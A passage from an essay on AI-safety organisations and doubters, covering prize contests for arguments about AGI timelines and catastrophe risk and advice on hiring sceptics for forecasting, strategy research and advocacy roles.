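An organisation can also pay doubters for their arguments without employing them. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was to follow. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund's staff resigned, which ended the competition.

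Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. The questions were how likely AGI was by 2043 and, if AGI came by 2070, how likely people were to lose control of it with catastrophic results. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that interest rates would be much higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within 30 years, whether they expected it to go well or badly. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing that human evolution shows how AI's abilities could suddenly outrun its alignment.

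David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 each, and Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won $25,000 each. Most of the winning essays gave reasons to expect AGI later or to fear it less, so the judges were willing to reward people who disagreed with the funder. But the judges did not endorse every conclusion, and they liked some essays for clearly defending conclusions they rejected. Open Philanthropy did not announce any change in its own probabilities when it named the winners.

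The Future Fund's design was better for finding out whether critics could change a funder's mind, because its largest prizes were reserved for critics who succeeded. But judges who refused to change their minds would never have to pay those prizes. The fund also promised smaller prizes, including some of $50,000, that did not depend on its probabilities changing. Open Philanthropy's critics could win even a first prize without changing its mind, but their essays might then not affect its grants.

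A contest is cheap for the number of doubters it reaches. The whole $225,000 is a little more than a year's pay for one senior researcher at Forethought, who would normally earn £130,000 to £150,000. But entrants answer the question the funder chose, and they aren't there later when staff make a decision that depends on the answer. A contest is most useful for questions that outsiders can study from public evidence, such as what interest rates imply about AI. It would not have uncovered the assumptions that worried Vaintrob, which may appear only in early drafts and conversations.

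### What to ask a candidate

In both hiring disputes, people tended not to distinguish between a candidate's credence, motivation, values and conduct. An employer can ask about each separately: how likely the candidate thinks transformative AI is, why they would work hard on it, what they would count as a good outcome, and how they would use what they learn.

Employers worry about a doubter's motivation because a doubter expects the work to be wasted. The best evidence of motivation may have little to do with AI. Forethought asked junior applicants for, among other things, a record of becoming obsessed with a project, committing to it and doing it well. A doubter who spent three years on a drug that would probably fail has shown more about their motivation than a believer who has only read about AI. An interest in the questions themselves also helps, though Dalton warned that people who do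 their best work purely out of curiosity might not suit Forethought, where staff regularly discuss which research matters most.

How much the answers matter depends on the job. Forecasting gains most from doubters, because averaging forecasts reduces error more when the forecasters' errors are less correlated. Suppose six forecasters each have a typical error of 20 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error only to 18.3 points. Adding a seventh forecaster who thinks like the others reduces it to 18.2. Adding one who is equally accurate but whose errors are unrelated to theirs reduces it to 15.9. Even if this person's typical error is 40 points, the group's falls to 16.7.

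The benefit of hiring people who doubt comes from independent errors, so hiring someone just for an unusual forecast would be a mistake. A candidate might have copied a low forecast from a well-known sceptic, just as another might have copied a high one. An interviewer can ask how the candidate reached the forecast and what would change it, and check how accurate their past forecasts were. Forecasters at a group like Epoch may see sensitive results, so the interviewer should also ask whether the candidate would want to speed AI up, and agree with them on any rules about conduct before they start.

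**Strategy research** requires someone who can reason as if the hypothesis were true. An employer could ask a candidate to suppose that AI takes over most research at a leading company in 2029, and to spend a day planning what a government should do in the following six months. A candidate who spends the day explaining why this won't happen has failed the exercise, however likely they think it is. It would be useful, though, to point out that the scenario omits who controls the company's computers, because the plan needs to account for that. Vaintrob wanted more objections of this kind, but an interviewer who expects only agreement could easily mistake them for a refusal to cooperate.

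A low credence matters more when the researcher chooses their own projects. A senior fellow who doubts that transformative AI is coming soon may rightly choose work whose benefits come late, which was the better choice for such a person in the scenario calculations. An organisation that needs plans for 2028 should agree with the fellow on what they will work on before hiring them, though one that already has several people planning for 2028 might be glad to have someone planning for 2045.

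**Advocacy** usually requires more belief. A campaigner who thinks the danger unlikely may lose votes by admitting it, and the job may gradually weaken their doubt. A doubter also has less reason to want a campaign to succeed if it would do harm in a future without transformative AI, as the campaign for strict licensing would.

But an advocate only needs to believe that the particular policy is worth having. A doubter could campaign wholeheartedly for incident reporting or legal protection of whistleblowers, and tell legislators that these would be useful even if AI never transforms anything. An employer might prefer the doubter for that campaign, because the doubter can speak to sceptical legislators without pretending to share their view.
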